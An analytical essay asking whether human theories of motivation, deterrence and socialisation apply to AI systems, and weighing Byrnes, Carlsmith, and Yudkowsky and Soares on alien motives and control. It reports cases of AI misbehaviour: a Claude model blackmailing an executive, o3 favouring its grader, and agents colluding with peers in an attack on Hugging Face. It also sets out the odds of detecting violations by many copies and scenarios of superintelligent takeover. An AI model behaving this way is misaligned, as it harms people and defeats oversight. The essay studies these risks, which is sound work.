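Being able to edit AI systems also makes theories of behaviour easier to test. A developer who suspects that praise makes a model honest can train two copies, one with praise and one without, and compare them, whereas a psychologist can't bring up the same child twice. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls the work of understanding and controlling how AI systems behave "behavioral science", and thinks it could be very powerful, especially if AI systems do much of the labour.

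### No rent to pay

An AI's motives could be less human than those of a green, scaly alien, according to Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014). An alien that evolved would probably care about things like food, injury and its young, and a social species might also care about loyalty and reputation. An AI need not care about any of these things for its own sake.

Human institutions rely heavily on people caring about these things. A fine works because the offender had other uses for the money, and prison works because it takes years from a limited life. Exclusion hurts because people need one another for company as well as for work and protection. A language model has no wage to lose and no other employer to go to, and it is unclear what prison would take from it. Principal-agent theory and deterrence theory therefore apply less well to language models, as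 does the part of socialisation that depends on making disapproval unpleasant.

Disapproval can still teach an AI system what a rule is, even if it gives the system no reason to care about the rule. The new care worker felt bad when she saw a resident frown, but she also learned that she had broken a rule. In the simulated cafés, GPT-5.6 Sol revised its belief about the hidden norm after it received a red X, although the mark took away nothing it needed.

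AI systems may also have wants that are easy to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares such wants to hunger. Good people feel hunger too, though it isn't a noble motive. Almost anyone would lie, cheat or steal if there were no other way to eat, so most stable organisations try to let their members meet their basic needs honestly. The essay proposes doing the same for AI systems, so that they can get what they want without misbehaving.

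This remedy works only if the wants have a limit. A hungry man stops stealing bread when he has eaten enough, but a collector of rare stamps may always want another. Developers might be able to satisfy a model that wanted a decent score on each task, but they could not satisfy one that wanted as much computing power as it could get.

Having no needs also removes some temptations. A human accountant might steal to cover gambling debts or school fees, but an AI system that keeps a company's books has neither. It may still act like someone who does, though. A Claude model blackmailed an executive more often when researchers amplified its representation of desperation. Theories about people under pressure may therefore predict what a model does even when it lacks the needs behind that pressure.

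### A thousand copies

A builder who cheats his customers will find it harder to get work in the same town. When thousands of copies of a model are each talking to a different customer, with no memory of each other's conversations, it is less clear whether a reputation would belong to the copy, the model or the company that made it. It is also unclear what to punish. Deleting a copy that broke a rule may make no difference to it if its conversation was about to end anyway, while retraining the model changes every copy, including those that behaved well.

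A copy of an AI system that starts afresh doesn't remember what earlier copies did, unless someone writes about the incident and the next model trains on the text. This weakens the economic idea that people keep their promises to protect their reputations. It also weakens deterrence and labelling theory, in which a boy becomes a thief partly because he and his neighbours remember what he did.

Resetting an AI system after each conversation can help people who want to manipulate it. A bank clerk may become suspicious after a con man's first or second attempt, but he can try as many times as he likes with an AI clerk that forgets each conversation. A story that works once will probably also work on other copies of the AI clerk.

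Copying can also help overseers. Suppose that each violation of a rule has a 1% chance of detection, independently of the others. Someone who breaks the rule once will escape 99 times out of 100. But if 1,000 copies of a model each break it once, the chance that overseers catch at least one is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

If 1,000 copies of an AI system share a disposition to misbehave, and developers have a 1% chance of catching each one, they would catch about ten on average. Even 69 copies would give them an even chance of catching at least one. The developers could then correct the disposition in all 1,000 copies, including the 990 or so that weren't caught, whereas police who catch one burglar can't reform all the others in the city.

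The calculation depends on the detections being independent, which is a reasonable assumption if reviewers read a random 1% of transcripts and recognise every violation they see. But if they read every transcript and can recognise only one kind of violation in a hundred, the detections may not be independent, because copies of one model may well all commit the same kind. There is then a 99% chance that the reviewers catch none of the violations, however many there are.

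Overseers would also learn of the problem late. If the copies acted one after another, the first detection would come at the hundredth violation on average. That delay might be tolerable if the model were padding expense claims, but not if it were helping people to build weapons. Rare violations would be even harder to catch. If each copy had a one in a thousand chance of breaking the rule, one violation would occur on average, and the chance of detecting any would fall to about 1%. The chance would be lower still if the copies broke the rule only where they expected nobody to notice.

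Carlsmith sees another advantage in having many instances of a system. If future systems follow instructions about as reliably as today's chatbots, and a few instances go wrong on strange inputs, people could use the rest to help deal with the problem. This assumes that the rest would not fail in the same way or join in, as hundreds of agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Approval as an inborn reward

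When children are about a year old, adults begin teaching them to say "please", not to hit, and to ask for things instead of screaming. According to *Endogenous alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, rewards and punishments work for this because children already have instincts that make them teachable. If AI systems lack similar instincts, theories of socialisation would lose the most accuracy when applied to them. Theories of cognitive dissonance and self-perception would also apply less well, to the extent that they depend on people wanting to think well of themselves.

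Steven Byrnes, who works on how to align a hypothetical AI that learns as the human brain does, has a detailed theory of these instincts. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he divides the brain into two systems. The learning system learns from experience, rather like a neural network. The steering system is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and reward signals that shape the learning. For example, it makes pain feel bad and eating feel good when you are hungry.

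In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) proposes that people also have social rewards. Sympathy reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that the friend is suffering. Approval reward works the same way when the friend is thinking about you. For example, you feel good if a colleague smiles as you explain an idea and bad if she winces.

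People also respond to approval they only imagine. A customer who finds a shop's till unattended may feel ashamed at the thought of what her friends would say if she took the money. Over time, Byrnes argues, such feelings develop into pride in being honest, and people come to follow norms when nobody is watching and to shun those who don't. He thinks this explains why people are not ruthless optimisers, meaning agents that do whatever best achieves their goals and treat everyone else as a tool or an obstacle. It also helps explain how people carry out long plans. Someone saving for a car can enjoy being sensible with money months before she buys it.

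Byrnes thinks that praising an AI system whenever it follows a rule would not be enough, because the system would learn to want people to notice it following rules, and would follow them only when it expected to be noticed. Approval reward avoids this problem in people because it responds to a person's own thoughts, which others can't see. Byrnes expects AI systems that get their abilities from reinforcement learning to lack anything similar unless programmers build it in, and he says nobody yet knows how to do that.

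Byrnes points to sociopaths as evidence that intelligence and concern for others are separate. He thinks approval reward is very weak in them, yet some are highly capable. Some readers object that nearly all the intelligent beings we know of are social, and that a deep understanding of other people may be hard to separate from empathy. Byrnes replies that people also use their understanding against their enemies, and gives the example of a torturer, who has to know that the victim has feelings.

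A stronger reply is that today's language models learned from text by people who have these drives. A model that predicts what people do will reproduce some of their kindness and shame, even if nothing inside it works like approval reward. Byrnes (2026) accepts this in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, but says that an AI can achieve impressive things either by imitating skilled people or by searching for actions that bring about a result. Imitation doesn't make an AI ruthless by default, because most people aren't ruthless, but he argues that search does, and that it tends to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

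Byrnes expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to depend on search. He explains why by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box with a simulated world for thousands of years. To build new sciences, as humanity did, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks the choice would have to depend on results, and that what the models had learned from people would gradually lose its influence.

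In the discussion beneath the essay, a reader suggested that reinforcement learning might make a model more capable while preserving the human-like goals it started with. People pursue results without being ruthless, so a good enough imitation of people might do the same. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* is more optimistic, proposing that simulating other people well may already bring a weak drive to please them, since people often enjoy doing what they expect others, even strangers, to like. AI systems might then become kinder as they got better at understanding instructions. Successful fraudsters count against this idea, because they understand their victims well and still rob them.

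Byrnes's claim that language models can't get far beyond what people have already written looks weaker than it did in February 2026, because models have since made new discoveries. Those discoveries don't refute his prediction that models trained to search for results will become more ruthless, and they make it more urgent. The evidence for that prediction is mixed so far. OpenAI's o3 increasingly favoured its grader's apparent preferences as reinforcement learning went on, but a smaller project found no such effect in Olmo 3. A better test would measure whether models at successive stages of training stay considerate when doing so lowers their reward.

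### When one side no longer needs the other

Many human institutions work because their members depend on one another and no single member can overpower the rest. Two neighbours who share a driveway, for example, have good reason to be decent to each other because either could make the other's life unpleasant. AI systems now depend on people for electricity and permission to run, but superintelligent ones might not. Norms enforced by mutual disapproval would then be much weaker, and so would contracts and legal penalties, because a court can't enforce a fine against a party stronger than the state.

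Byrnes wrote a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about whether good conduct could survive such an imbalance. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught. The pessimist argues that a superintelligent AI could think of lies nobody would ever discover, so nothing would hold it back. If it wanted people to admire it, it might brainwash them into doing so.

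The optimist replies that Byrnes dreads getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet he will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them in public, as long as he is sure he is right. He seems to be protecting his own idea of himself as an honest person. People can also care how they would look to a cartoon character, even though it can't find out what they do. Byrnes concludes that such motives can withstand extreme differences in power but don't arise automatically.

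Byrnes uses a wine lover called Bob to suggest where pride might come from. Bob may be proud of his knowledge of wine because people he admires care about wine, or because he loves drinking it. For honesty, Byrnes thinks it is more promising to start from something the AI itself enjoys. An AI that wanted a particular person's approval would probably learn to seem honest, because the person reacts to how honest it seems. An AI that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things might come to take pride in telling people the truth. In psychologists' terms, he is favouring intrinsic over extrinsic motivation. He admits that the plan is convoluted and that he may like it partly because of his own temperament.

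Institutions sometimes control a stronger party, as when elected governments give orders to armies that could overthrow them. Byrnes thinks such arrangements last because nearly everyone involved is proud to follow the norms, and that a good constitution can't quickly fix a society in which most people aren't. If he is right, a constitution would not make an army of AI systems without that pride any safer.

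A more practical reply is to prevent the imbalance by limiting what AI systems can access and do, which Carlsmith calls control. He thinks control can be useful without being perfect, because when taking power would be hard and risky for a system, its own motives don't have to restrain it as much.

### Do safe motives have to be human-like?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI systems will have alien motives and that this will be fatal. In their view, training keeps whatever drives happen to produce highly rewarded behaviour, leaving a complicated tangle that nobody intended. They argue that the world that best satisfied those drives would contain almost nothing that people value, and that a superintelligent system could take control and create that world.

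*If AIs are trained on human data…*, on the book's website, accepts that learning from human text makes human-like motives more likely but says that it "doesn't help much". It draws a comparison with a million monkeys with typewriters, which are much more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than the complete works of Shakespeare but still won't produce either.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that partly human motives would not be enough for a good outcome. Its example is a superintelligence that shares every human value except the love of novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day for ever. It also suggests that picking up values from one's surroundings is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure. This is close to Byrnes's view that socialisation depends on inborn drives.

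*If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* argues that the good behaviour of current models is not reassuring, because superintelligent systems would have options that no earlier system had. It compares this with food, since nearly everything people eat in a modern city would have been an extreme option for their ancestors, who had no chance to show that they would like ice cream.

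Carlsmith wrote his reply shortly before joining Anthropic, though he was speaking only for himself. He agrees that AI systems may well have strange motives, and that a system trusted to reshape the whole future would need almost perfect ones. But he doesn't think developers should try to build such a system. A system that follows instructions safely mainly needs to refuse to deceive people, to seize power or to resist being shut down. This restraint applies to actions rather than outcomes. Someone who refuses to lie might still refuse when one lie now would prevent five later, because they aren't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world.

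Carlsmith argues that such restraint can work without being quite human. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. The second system will be safe as long as the two concepts also lead to the same behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually faces. Similarly, a program that recognises cats in photographs can be reliable on ordinary new photographs even though it may not identify cats as people do and carefully altered pictures can fool it.

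He thinks that recognising a cat in a new photograph requires a less exact idea of cats than creating the most cat-like image possible. Some invented figures illustrate why this matters. Suppose that schmonesty permits a dishonest act in one case in a thousand. If the AI meets ten unrelated temptations, the chance that schmonesty permits it to give in to any of them is only about 1%. But if the AI wants something badly and searches through 10,000 dishonest plans, schmonesty will permit about ten of them, and the AI needs only one to get what it wants.

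Researchers call this problem the nearest unblocked strategy, and Carlsmith accepts that it is serious. A clever person with ordinary scruples may also find a technically honest way to cheat, so the problem isn't limited to strange motives. He also recognises that the restraint must have the right strength. If it is too weak, the system will override it when enough is at stake, and if it is too strong, the system may become too cautious to be useful.

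Yudkowsky and Soares expect that among an AI's many preferences, at least one will be impossible to satisfy fully. If so, no plan could keep AI systems content by meeting their wants. Carlsmith replies that one such preference doesn't determine what the system will do, because the system may be satisfied enough with its honest options, averse to the means of taking power, or afraid of failing.

He also observed in November 2025 that when AI systems had misbehaved, it was mostly for reasons people could understand, such as finishing a task. The Hugging Face attack fits, since many of the agents acted to help their "peers", and it shows that familiar motives can lead to serious harm.

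The two sides need different things to be true.

| Question | What Yudkowsky and Soares need | What Carlsmith needs |
|---|---|---|
| What do strange motives lead to in new situations? | Attempts to gain power | Obedience, or odd behaviour that isn't catastrophic |
| What happens when a lasting goal conflicts with restraint? | The goal wins, or finds a way round | Restraint holds |
| How hard is it to take power? | So easy that a slight wish for power is enough | Hard enough, at least for the next generations of AI, that a slight wish isn't |
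| How different are dangerous situations from training? | Radically and unavoidably different | Similar enough for developers to study the change safely |
| Why do models behave well in tests? | For reasons that won't last | For reasons that will last, and not to mislead the testers |

Carlsmith's main criticism is that Yudkowsky and Soares show AI motives will be imperfect, then mostly assume the imperfections will lead to disaster. This is a good objection when people can still limit an AI system's options and test it in situations close to the ones it will face. It is much less reassuring about a superintelligence that can search through vast numbers of plans. Carlsmith calls relying on alien motives at that level of capability extremely dangerous. He hopes less capable systems will help researchers find an alternative first, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect that help to come in time.

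If Carlsmith is right, an AI system could be safe even if no theory of human motivation explained its behaviour. But, as he acknowledges, its behaviour would be harder to predict. We know where people's honesty tends to fail, such as in expense claims and compliments on a friend's haircut. With schmonesty, developers would have to find out by testing.
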